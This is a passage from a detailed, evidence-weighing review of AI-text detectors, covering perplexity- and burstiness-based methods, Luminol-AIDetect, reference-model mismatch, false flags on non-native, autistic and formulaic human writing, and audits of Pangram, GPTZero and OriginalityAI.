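Perplexity depends only on the average surprise per token, so texts with different patterns of surprise can get the same score. Five tokens with 3 bits of surprise each have the same perplexity as four tokens with 1 bit each and one with 11. Burstiness scores are meant to separate such cases. A simple version takes the standard deviation of the tokens' surprise, which is 0 bits in the first case and 4 in the second. It treats low variation as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Other versions compare whole sentences, or measure how sharply surprise changes from one token to the next. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* combines several such measures in a trained classifier.

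These scores use information that perplexity leaves out, but the standard deviation also needs a baseline. A list of chemical names and a plain set of instructions differ in how much the predictability of their words varies, whoever wrote them. In a short text, one unusual name can determine the result.

A more recent score measures how much a text's probability changes with temperature. *SPADE* (2026), a study of a different detection method, calls it NTS. The detector scores the same text using the model's probabilities at a high temperature and a low one, then takes the difference. In the three-option example, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raises the first option's probability from 52% to 91% and lowers the third's from 20% to 2%. A text made up of first choices therefore becomes much more probable at the low temperature, while a text with many third choices becomes much less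 probable.

### Luminol-AIDetect: perplexity after shuffling

Luminol-AIDetect, which La Cava and Tagarelli published in April 2026, reorders the text without replacing any words. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and leaves the paragraphs in place. If the text is a single sentence, it shuffles the words. The reference model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, then computes the perplexity of the original and the shuffled copy.

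Suppose shuffling raises the perplexity from 12 to 18. The detector computes five numbers from this pair: the sum (30), the difference (6), the ratio (1.5), the logarithm of the ratio (0.41) and the percentage change (50%). For each kind of text, such as news or recipes, La Cava and Tagarelli had already fitted probability curves to these numbers, one for human examples and one for machine examples. The detector checks which curve makes each number more probable, then labels the text human or machine by majority. It can leave out any number that is very improbable under both curves, and it can withhold a verdict if no numbers remain.

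The votes are not independent, because the ratio, its logarithm and the percentage change contain exactly the same information, and together these three can outvote the other two. Its inventors call the method zero-shot because they don't train the language model, but it needs labelled human and machine texts to fit its curves, so it lies between a zero-shot detector and a trained one.

La Cava and Tagarelli argue that language models write locally coherent text without an overall plan, so shuffling damages machine text more than human text. They measured larger changes for machine text, but the ratio of shuffled to original perplexity can also be larger because the original perplexity was lower. If shuffling raises a machine text's perplexity from 8 to 20 and a human text's from 14 to 20, the ratios are 2.5 and 1.4, although both shuffled copies are equally predictable. Some of the signal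 may therefore come from the original text's perplexity.

They tested the detector on eight kinds of text from RAID, with machine texts from 11 generators. RAID dates from 2024, so the machine texts are no newer than that. The average error rates were as follows:

| Score | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 20.8% | 12.4% |
| Entropy | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| GLTR | 5.4% | 5.1% |
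| Log-likelihood | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Log-rank | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% |

A classifier fitted to examples turned the first five scores into verdicts, so those rates are probably better than a threshold taken from elsewhere would give.

Luminol had the lowest false positive rate, about 0.001, but it missed nearly twice as many machine texts as Binoculars. A stricter threshold may explain part of that low rate, since La Cava and Tagarelli did not compare the detectors at equal false positive rates.

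Its weakest result was on research abstracts, where it missed 15.3% of machine texts, compared with 2.1% for Binoculars and 3.3% for Fast-DetectGPT. It flagged only 0.2% of the human abstracts. Most of the errors involved models from one company, Cohere. La Cava and Tagarelli also found that abstracts were much harder to read than the other kinds of text, and that the machine abstracts used to fit the curves were easier to read than those in the test. The curves may therefore be a poor fit for the machine abstracts in the test, and the same could happen in any field where the examples used to fit the curves differ from the texts being checked.

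The low false positive rate also depends on the reference model. When La Cava and Tagarelli replaced GPT-Neo with the older GPT-2, the rate rose by 0.061. That would mean flagging about 6% of human texts instead of 0.1%, though they call the increase slight.

### When another model wrote the text

In most real cases the reference model did not generate the text, and the mismatch can raise or lower the score. Suppose the reference model still gives the three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the generator gives them 0.85, 0.1 and 0.05. Even when the generator samples freely at temperature 1, its 100-token passages score 3.2 on average with Fast-DetectGPT. If the generator's probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is −4.5, well below the typical human score that Bao and colleagues report.

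Instruction tuning often narrows a model's choices, so a detector that uses a base model as its reference can detect text from a chatbot even when the chatbot samples without restriction. With the same two reference models, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT's text but only 0.87 on text from GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. Bao and colleagues suspect that the tuning accounts for the gap.

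When the generator is an untuned model, using a different model as the reference usually makes detection worse. Bao and colleagues measured only a slight fall in AUROC on five older models, but several of those generators were trained on the Pile, the same public collection of text as the reference models. On news continuations by Llama 13B, which had different training data, the AUROC fell from 0.95 with the generator as reference to 0.73 with the substitute models. For Llama 2 13B it fell from 0.93 to 0.70. GLTR had a similar limitation. *DeepTrust* (2022), which considered GLTR for screening financial text, notes that it was effective on text from GPT-2 and BERT but worse on text from other models.

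A larger reference model does not reliably improve detection. Mitchell and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better at scoring other models' text than the larger GPT-J, and they cite a bigger study that also favoured small models for DetectGPT's kind of comparison, possibly because a small model's predictions are less specific to that model. In *Glimpse*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for the chatbots of 2024. They attributed Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of only 0.91 on GPT-4's text to the gap between a small open reference model and a large commercial generator.

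*Glimpse* uses a commercial model, GPT-3.5, as the reference. The provider returned probabilities only for the actual token and a few top alternatives, but Fast-DetectGPT needs the whole distribution to compute μ and σ. *Glimpse* estimates the rest by assuming that the remaining probabilities decline regularly, for example by a constant factor from each rank to the next. The average AUROC on text from five commercial models rose to about 0.95. The reference model's similarity to the model that wrote the text may therefore matter more than its size alone. The method works only as long as a provider releases some token probabilities.

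Language produces an even larger mismatch. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars rarely flagged human text in languages scarce in its models' training data, but it also often missed ChatGPT's text in those languages. They suspect that the reference models were too weak in these languages to predict even machine-written text. In La Cava and Tagarelli's 2026 comparison, which covered news articles in 18 languages, Binoculars missed 0.3% of machine texts in English. On average across all the languages, it missed 82%, while Fast-DetectGPT missed 58% and Luminol 8.7%.

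Researchers now often compute the older scores with newer reference models. *SPADE* tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with three pairs of models, built on Falcon 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each pair scores the same text differently and needs its own threshold, so two people who check an essay with "Fast-DetectGPT" may be using quite different detectors.

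## Which human writing is flagged, and why

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that detectors flag some groups of people far more often than others. In March 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.AI and one from OpenAI, on 179 essays. Chinese learners of English wrote 91 of them, in 2020 or earlier, for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old, wrote the other 88.

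On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (97.8%) were flagged by at least one detector. That is the risk for a student whose teacher tries all seven and believes the worst result. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), a review of the field, mistakenly gives 97.8% as the rate of a single detector.

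To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, the average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was flagged by all seven detectors. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

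The second result is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had chosen many of the words in the simplified essays, so flagging them may have been correct. The first result is more telling because the detectors flagged the improved TOEFL essays far less often than the human-written originals, even though ChatGPT had chosen words in the improved versions.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence about native language itself, because the writers also differed in age, schooling and task, and 13-year-olds may make spelling mistakes that raise perplexity. Liang and colleagues looked for the same pattern among professionals in the abstracts of 1,574 accepted papers from a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English is not the native language wrote abstracts with lower perplexity, and the difference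 remained when the researchers controlled for the papers' review ratings. But a p-value of 0.035 in a sample of that size suggests a small difference, and an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language. Liang and colleagues also note that their essay samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, then four years old.

### Mistakes and small vocabularies

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and got the opposite result. They scored 450 essays by learners who had studied Czech for at least two years and 450 of similar length by native schoolchildren, along with smaller sets by more advanced writers. They also scored Liang and colleagues' English essays with the same reference model. If the surprise is in natural logarithms, the figures convert to perplexity as follows:

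| Essays | Number | Average surprise per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, learners | 450 | 3.48 | 32 |
| Czech, native schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 | 24 |
| Czech, proficient learners | 29 | 2.97 | 19 |
| Czech, native speakers aged 16–18 | 29 | 2.85 | 17 |
| English, TOEFL | 91 | 2.50 | 12 |
| English, US eighth-graders | 88 | 2.99 | 20 |

In the English rows, the learners' essays were more predictable by about 1.2 standard deviations, which confirms the original finding with a newer reference model. In Czech they were less predictable by about half a standard deviation. The change of model can't explain this reversal, but the difference between the two small Czech groups could be due to chance.

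Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to the combined effect of learners' limited vocabulary, which makes the next word easier to guess, and their mistakes, which make it harder. Czech words change their endings far more than English words do, so learners have more chances to make mistakes, and in Czech these outweigh the effect of limited vocabulary. The proficient learners' essays were much less surprising than those of the larger group, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a detector based on perplexity is most likely to flag learners who no longer make mistakes but still rely on common words.

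### How far other detectors depend on perplexity

Al Ali and colleagues then tested three detectors. They built two themselves, neither of which computes perplexity: a naive Bayes classifier, which judges a text by how often each word occurs in human and machine examples, and RobeCzech, a Czech language model that they trained to classify text. The third was Plagramme, a commercial tool whose workings are secret, so it may use perplexity. These are the shares of human texts that each one flagged:

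| Detector | Learners | Native schoolchildren | Proficient learners | Native, 16–18 | Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 80.2% |
| RobeCzech | 47.6% | 28.4% | 89.7% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| RobeCzech with added noise | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% | 35.0% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

Much of RobeCzech's apparent bias against learners came from formatting. The schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, characters that keep two words on the same line, and rare characters apparently made RobeCzech more likely to classify a text as human. When the researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, the share of schoolchildren's essays it flagged rose from 28.4% to 57.6%, above the learners' rate. They then added random characters and spacing to the training and test texts to stop the model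 from relying on such clues. After that, it flagged the schoolchildren slightly more often than the learners, but the proficient learners somewhat more often than the native teenagers.

None of the three detectors was consistently more likely to flag learners' writing. Their scores were also only weakly related to predictability. Within a set of texts that were all human or all machine-made, the average correlation between a detector's score and the text's surprise was never stronger than 0.2, so surprise accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in scores.

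Plagramme still flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is a large improvement on the 61.2% average of 2023, although Liang and colleagues published their data that year and a developer could have trained on it. Low perplexity does not seem to cause the remaining gap. Plagramme's scores for these essays had almost no correlation with surprise, and more surprising essays got slightly higher scores, not lower ones. A detector can therefore disadvantage learners even when its scores are barely related to predictability.

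Other trained detectors do seem to learn to rely on predictability from their examples. *MAGE* (2023) presents a large collection of human and machine texts and a detector trained on it. The human texts that this detector wrongly flagged had much lower perplexity than those it classified correctly, and about the same as the machine texts it correctly flagged. This is compatible with a weak overall correlation, because a detector may use many features and still make most of its mistakes on the most predictable human texts. The two studies also used different detectors and languages.

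### The same manuscript before and after editing

When two groups of people write different texts, any difference in their scores may come from the topic or the task. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing each text with an edited copy. They used 135,389 documents that non-native speakers sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025. Just over half came from its academic editing service and 38% from its service for admission essays. Human editors corrected the grammar and improved the wording. The company allowed them to use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite anything. In the median document, additions and deletions together came to 17.5% of the original length.

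Jeong works for Wordvice, which supplied the data. The company has an interest in the conclusion that a high score may reflect good editing, since a detector could flag its customers' manuscripts.

For 104,752 of the documents, dating from 2018 to 2022, AI authorship is very unlikely. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on both versions. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, which for most detectors amounts to a fixed cut-off on the raw score:

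| Detector | What it flags | Unedited texts flagged | Edited texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | average log-rank below 5.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GLTR | rank statistic above 0.5 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Log-likelihood | average log-probability above −5 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Entropy | average entropy below 4 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | log-probability above the expected value | 25.2% | 31.6% |
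| LastDE+ | discrepancy above 0 | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| BiScope | backward surprise below 9 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | variance of surprise below 5 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | ratio above 1.5 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | ratio above 1 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | own probability above 0.5 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | own probability above 0.5 | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | own probability above 0.5 | 16.7% | 7.6% |

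The last three are trained detectors. LastDE+ measures how surprise changes between neighbouring parts of a text, DetectLLM-LRR compares measures of likelihood and rank, and BiScope also measures how well a text predicts earlier tokens.

### How much the cut-offs explain

The cut-offs explain most of the rates near 100%. The likelihood detector's cut-off, an average log-probability of −5, is equivalent to a perplexity of about 148, and the detector flagged every text below that perplexity. It would flag nearly all the human texts in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, which had an average perplexity of 40. The rank detector's cut-off is just as easy to meet. It corresponds to a geometric mean position of about 245th in the model's list of predictions, while the unedited manuscripts' average score of 0.982 corresponds to a position between 4th and 5th.

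Park and colleagues conclude that detectors based on token predictability often mislabel academic writing by non-native speakers as machine output. But the study's cut-offs would flag almost any fluent prose, including that of native speakers, and the study has no native speakers' writing for comparison. The researchers left the cut-offs untuned so that they could compare all 13 detectors under one rule, and they acknowledge that the absolute rates of mislabeling depend on this choice.

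Fast-DetectGPT's 25.2% is also partly due to its cut-off. A score of 0.5 on the common scale means a text is exactly as surprising as the reference model predicts. In the original tests by Bao and colleagues, human news articles scored close to that point, while machine articles scored around 3 on the detector's usual scale. A threshold set between the two groups would flag fewer people.

The figure for Binoculars may be misleading in the other direction. Binoculars flags text as machine-written when its ratio is below 0.901, but the conversion that Park and colleagues describe gives higher AI scores to higher ratios and flags those above 1. If their ratio is the same as the original one, their scale is reversed. The unedited manuscripts' average score of 0.384 would then correspond to a ratio of about 0.905, just above the original threshold, and the original rule might have flagged a large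 share of them. If they inverted the ratio before converting it, the scale is correct and Binoculars flagged almost nobody.

Hans and colleagues provide better evidence on how Binoculars classifies learners' writing. They tested it on essays from EssayForum, a website where non-native speakers practise academic writing, and it correctly classified 99.67% of them both before and after grammar correction. But these practice essays may differ from research manuscripts, so the result does not settle how Binoculars would classify the manuscripts.

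The cut-offs explain less about the trained detectors, which output their own probabilities. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output, flagged 93.1% of the unedited texts at its ordinary threshold.

### What editing changed

The comparison between edited and unedited versions is more reliable than the absolute rates. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's flagging rate by 6.4 percentage points and LastDE+'s by 7.4, while MAGE flagged fewer than half as many texts after editing as before. Elsewhere, the paper gives somewhat different figures for the same period, but the changes are in the same directions, with Fast-DetectGPT rising from 24.7% to 30.1% and MAGE falling from 21.9% to 8.9%.

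The change in score does not depend on the cut-off, but the change in the share flagged does, because a detector that already flags 99.8% of texts has almost no room to flag more. Park and colleagues say that neither change depends on the cut-off, since both versions faced the same rule.

Editing made the texts score as slightly more machine-like on all four of the oldest detectors. The average shift was 0.44 standard deviations for entropy and 0.19 for log-likelihood. More heavily edited documents tended to shift further, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.34. This is what we would expect from the Czech study, since editors remove the mistakes that make learners' writing surprising. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's shifts, so the shifts depend a good deal on what the editors changed.

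By contrast, polishing made the essays in Liang and colleagues' study less suspicious. They had asked ChatGPT for richer vocabulary, which makes text less predictable, whereas the Wordvice editors mostly kept the writers' vocabulary. In a sample of 6,000 documents, editing raised the share of distinct words only from 0.407 to 0.412 and lengthened the average word by about a twentieth of a letter. A student can't assume that better English will prevent a flag, since correcting errors and varying the vocabulary can move the same score in opposite directions.

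MAGE's results also show that trained detectors use more than predictability. Editing made the manuscripts slightly more predictable, but MAGE's false positive rate fell overall, and in the most heavily edited documents it fell from 25.3% to 9.4%. A detector that relied only on predictability should have flagged more of the manuscripts after editing.

After 2022, editing had much less effect. It raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate by 1.6 points, compared with 5.4 before, and lowered MAGE's by 3.1 points, compared with 13.0. Park and colleagues suggest that authors' drafts had become more polished as the use of language models spread. Some authors may have used one before sending their work to an editor, so flags on these later texts are not necessarily mistakes.

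The study included no machine-written texts, so it doesn't show whether editing would shift their scores in the same way. It does show that a human editor can change a detector's classification, but not that learners are worse off than native speakers.

### Posts from autism forums

Some autistic people say that others mistake their writing for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite a professor and a student who were accused of using AI, and two writers who ran several detectors on their own work and got far more false positives than the detector companies advertise. These accounts show that such accusations happen, but not whether autistic people face them more often than others.

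Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, with at most one from each author. Some came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the rest from 12 general forums with similar first-person stories and requests for advice. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 posts of more than 300 words, cutting each to exactly 300. The detector flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the rest, a gap of about five posts in a thousand. The odds of a flag were 50% higher for the autism forums when perplexity, burstiness, word length, sentence length and date were held constant.

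Low perplexity doesn't explain why the detector flagged posts from the autism forums, which had about the same perplexity and burstiness as the other posts, or slightly more. This result doesn't support Emi's argument that neurodivergent students are at risk for the same reason as learners of English. In the full collection, the detector flagged predictable posts more often, but among posts of equal length, perplexity made no clear difference. Chambers and Kelley point out that earlier research describes autistic language as both repetitive and full of unusual phrases, traits that would move perplexity in opposite directions.

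The groups are also imprecise, because some people who post in autism forums are not autistic and some autistic people post in general ones. Chambers and Kelley removed authors who appeared in both groups and removed general posts that mentioned autism, but they could not confirm anyone's diagnosis. They suspect that this mixing makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. It might, but people also discuss different subjects in the two sets of forums, and a detector that reacts to subject matter could produce the same result even if autistic people write no differently. The collection runs to 2024, so a few of the flagged posts may be machine-written.

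This appears to be the same kind of OpenAI detector that flagged 93.1% of the unedited manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts. Either its results depend heavily on genre, or the two teams set it up differently. The gap between the studies is far larger than the gap between groups of writers within the Reddit study.

Length may matter for other groups as well. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin, which sells the detector it was testing, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

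### Memorised texts

Detectors can mistake famous documents for machine output. Emi scored the Declaration of Independence with GPT-2 and found it predictable throughout, especially in the first sentence, which other texts quote most often. GPTZero flagged the US Constitution, and its creator, Edward Tian, also blames repetition in the training data, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

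Hans and colleagues tested 11 famous texts with Binoculars, and three scored as machine-written. The Constitution had the lowest score. Eleven texts are too few to give a reliable rate of false flags, but the result shows that Binoculars doesn't flag every famous text.

Comparing a text's surprise with the model's entropy does not solve the problem, although it solved most of the capybara problem. Suppose that a model has memorised a passage so well that it gives each correct token a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%. The actual token carries 0.0145 bits of surprise. The entropy is

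0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.081 bits,

because the model allows for the rare case in which the text departs from what it remembers. The real passage never does. Its surprise is therefore only 18% of the expected value, and if both of Binoculars' models had memorised it equally well, the score would be 0.18. Fast-DetectGPT would give 100 such tokens a score of about 1.0 and 900 of them a score of about 3.0, the average for machine-written news in the tests by Bao and colleagues. The Constitution's actual score of 0.76 shows that real memorisation is much less complete than this.

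Hans and colleagues argue that flagging the Constitution is consistent with what their detector measures, which is whether a language model would be likely to produce a text. A model would be likely to produce the Constitution. They say flagging memorised text may even be useful to someone looking for plagiarism. For a student, however, the difference between memorised and machine-written text matters, because an essay with long quotations from famous works may look more machine-like than one without them. Removing the quotations before scoring would be a simple precaution.

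Emi says that detectors based on perplexity very often flag Wikipedia articles, which most developers include in their training data, but he gives no rate. In the closest measurement, Al Ali and colleagues found that Plagramme flagged 2% of real Czech Wikipedia articles, naive Bayes 9.4% and RobeCzech 15.2%. Naive Bayes and RobeCzech don't compute perplexity, and Plagramme may not either, so these figures don't test Emi's claim directly. Emi also expects the problem to grow as companies train on more of the web. That would concern anyone who publishes online, though a page that a model has trained on once is less predictable than a document it has trained on thousands of times.

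### Abstracts and literature reviews

A text can also be predictable because its genre leaves the writer few choices. Abstracts, for example, state an aim, a method and a result in an expected order, often in stock phrases. Likelihood detectors treat this predictability directly as evidence of machine writing. Methods that correct for entropy should make fewer of these errors, though the work of a writer who always follows convention still scores as unusually predictable.

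Naive Bayes wrongly flagged 80.2% of Czech thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, and RobeCzech wrongly flagged 66.2%. Naive Bayes only counts words, so the predictability that a language model measures can't be the direct cause of its errors. Its human training examples came mostly from newspapers and magazines, and it may have learned to treat formal vocabulary as a sign of GPT-4o. Plagramme flagged only 4% of the same kind of abstract. It flagged 11% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, although their average surprise was practically the same (2.33 against 2.34). Some of those later flags may be correct, and with only 100 abstracts in each sample, the increase could also be due to chance.

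The evidence here on literature reviews is second-hand. Mikros cites a 2023 study by Dalalah and Dalalah, which found that detectors were especially prone to flag the literature review sections of academic work. He suggests that the formal, formulaic style of these sections resembles a language model's. He also cites Rashidi and colleagues, who found in the same year that detection software wrongly flagged around 8% of human manuscripts in some types of medical journal. Neither finding shows that predictability caused the flagging.

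More recent commercial detectors do much better on English abstracts. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 from 2013 to 2015. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be up to about 1%, but not close to the Czech figures. A detector that Karr and colleagues built on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, flagged 46.7% of the same abstracts, so weaker methods can still mistake human-written abstracts for machine output.

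Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The rates varied widely between fields:

| Field | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 15.2% |

Karr and colleagues do not count these as false positives, because nobody knows which authors used AI. They found that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35, and they warn institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. But that analysis mixed the original abstracts with versions rewritten by a language model, so it can't show that such words cause errors on human writing. The older abstracts suggest that they usually don't, since neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from that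 period, and theologians wrote formal prose in 2013 too. AI use probably explains many of the newer flags, although authors who write without AI may also have picked up some of its style.

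## Detectors trained on examples

Companies that sell detectors have a reply to much of this criticism. Pangram and GPTZero train neural networks on texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. These networks can use any difference between the two groups, so they don't have to rely on perplexity.

Emi makes this argument for Pangram. One of his objections to perplexity is that it can't improve with experience, whereas Pangram's false positive rate fell from 2% to 1%, then to 0.1% and 0.01%, as the company trained on more human writing. He overstates the contrast, because more human writing also helps the user of a perplexity detector choose a better threshold, and AdaDetectGPT learns from examples how to weigh each log-probability. But under a given reference model, perplexity always ranks two texts in the same order, while training can change a neural network's ranking. The four rates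 are the company's own, and Emi describes no test behind them.

### How developers train a detector

A trained detector takes a text and outputs a probability that a machine wrote it. For each training example, the detector's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If it gives a human essay a 90% chance of being machine-written, the correct label has only 10% and the penalty is 2.30. If it gives the essay a 10% chance, the penalty is 0.11. Training adjusts the detector to lower the average penalty, and nobody specifies which features of the text it should use.

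The human and machine examples used to train a detector should differ only in who wrote them. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram trains on human texts together with "synthetic mirrors", machine-written texts that closely match them. Formatting can also reveal which texts are machine-written. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from a collection of scientific papers: the human text is entirely in lower case, with spaces before the punctuation, while the machine text has normal capitals. A network trained on such texts could learn that capital letters indicate a machine.

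Pangram reduces false positives with hard-negative mining. In general, developers using this technique run the current version of a detector on a large collection of human texts, add the ones it flags to the training set with the label "human", retrain the network, and repeat the process. A version that flags 2% of a million human texts yields 20,000 examples of human writing that it misclassifies. But the technique can only correct errors on kinds of writing that the company has collected.

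GPTZero users can dispute a verdict, and the company groups the disputed documents to see which kinds of writing need more training data. The company's training collection includes 16 million news documents and 8 million web articles, but only 234,000 essays.

### The Jabarian and Imas audit

Jabarian and Imas, who declare no financial conflict of interest, published their audit in September 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every passage. The audit compared three commercial detectors with OpenAI's free RoBERTa detector, which learned from GPT-2's output. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rates were as follows, with a range where they varied by model:

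| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

GPTZero missed fewer passages than Pangram from three of the four models, but it flagged about 14 human passages and Pangram flagged none. Pangram's actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, because the audit had only 1,992 human passages, too few to confirm the advertised 0.01%. RoBERTa's result shows that training on examples doesn't prevent errors if the examples are out of date.

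The audit also looked separately at passages under 50 words, about 160 of which were written by people. Pangram flagged 1.9% of the short Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews, compared with 3.0% and 3.3% for GPTZero. In every genre except news, Pangram missed at most 7% of each model's short passages, and GPTZero missed at most 20%. Pangram missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's short news passages and GPTZero missed 44%, but every news rate is a multiple of one ninth, so each probably rests on only nine passages. OriginalityAI rejected some short passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison.

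They then ran all the machine passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection. Depending on the genre and model, Pangram missed 0–5% of the rewritten passages, OriginalityAI 2–21% and GPTZero 26–77%. Adam and colleagues later reported nearly the opposite ranking on text from a range of rewriting tools, with GPTZero catching 93.5% and Pangram 49.7%. GPTZero is their own company's product, and it had apparently been trained on output from the same rewriting services.

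### Fixing the false positive rate first

Because detectors' scales differ, Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide what share of human writing it is willing to flag, which they call a policy cap. For each detector, it then finds a threshold that keeps false positives within the cap, and compares how much machine text the detectors miss. These are the shares missed under three caps:

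| Detector | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% | 0–0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

GPTZero missed 100% of the machine text when the share of human passages wrongly flagged had to stay below 0.5%, because almost all its scores were close to 0 or 1. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9. No threshold could separate those passages from machine text, so GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

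Checking a cap on false positives also takes enough human writing. Jabarian and Imas tested a cap of 0.01%, but a single false positive among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. They again chose the thresholds using the same passages they scored, so a university would need to check its own threshold on a separate sample of its students' older work. Even if a 0.5% cap held, it would allow 50 false flags for every 10,000 essays written without AI.

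### How far the result carries

All the human passages in the audit date from before 2020, and none are learners' essays or academic papers. Many come from public datasets, which GPTZero also collects for training, so its training data may include some of them. Novels make up half of the collection, and some of the human excerpts from them contain no full stops. This helped raise the average reading-grade score of the human novel excerpts to 44.8, compared with 8 to 10 for the machine versions. A detector could recognise the excerpts without full stops by punctuation alone.

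Several studies from 2026 fill some of these gaps. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, checked essays by applicants to an American master's programme in public policy. The research group Epoch AI used passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used abstracts from a leading science journal, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages from a control period. They found these false positive rates:

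| Study | Human writing | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | applicants before ChatGPT, about five essays each | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–18 | 0.02% | not tested |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | not tested |

The rates in the first row are for applicants with at least one flagged essay, so the rates per essay are lower. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its detector. Competitors' figures for each other's detectors are also informative, since they have no reason to overstate each other's accuracy. Adam and Cui report in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking* that Pangram flagged 0.10% of human texts, about the same as GPTZero's 0.08%.

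OriginalityAI did worse. In the Epoch AI test it flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, 16 of them fiction.

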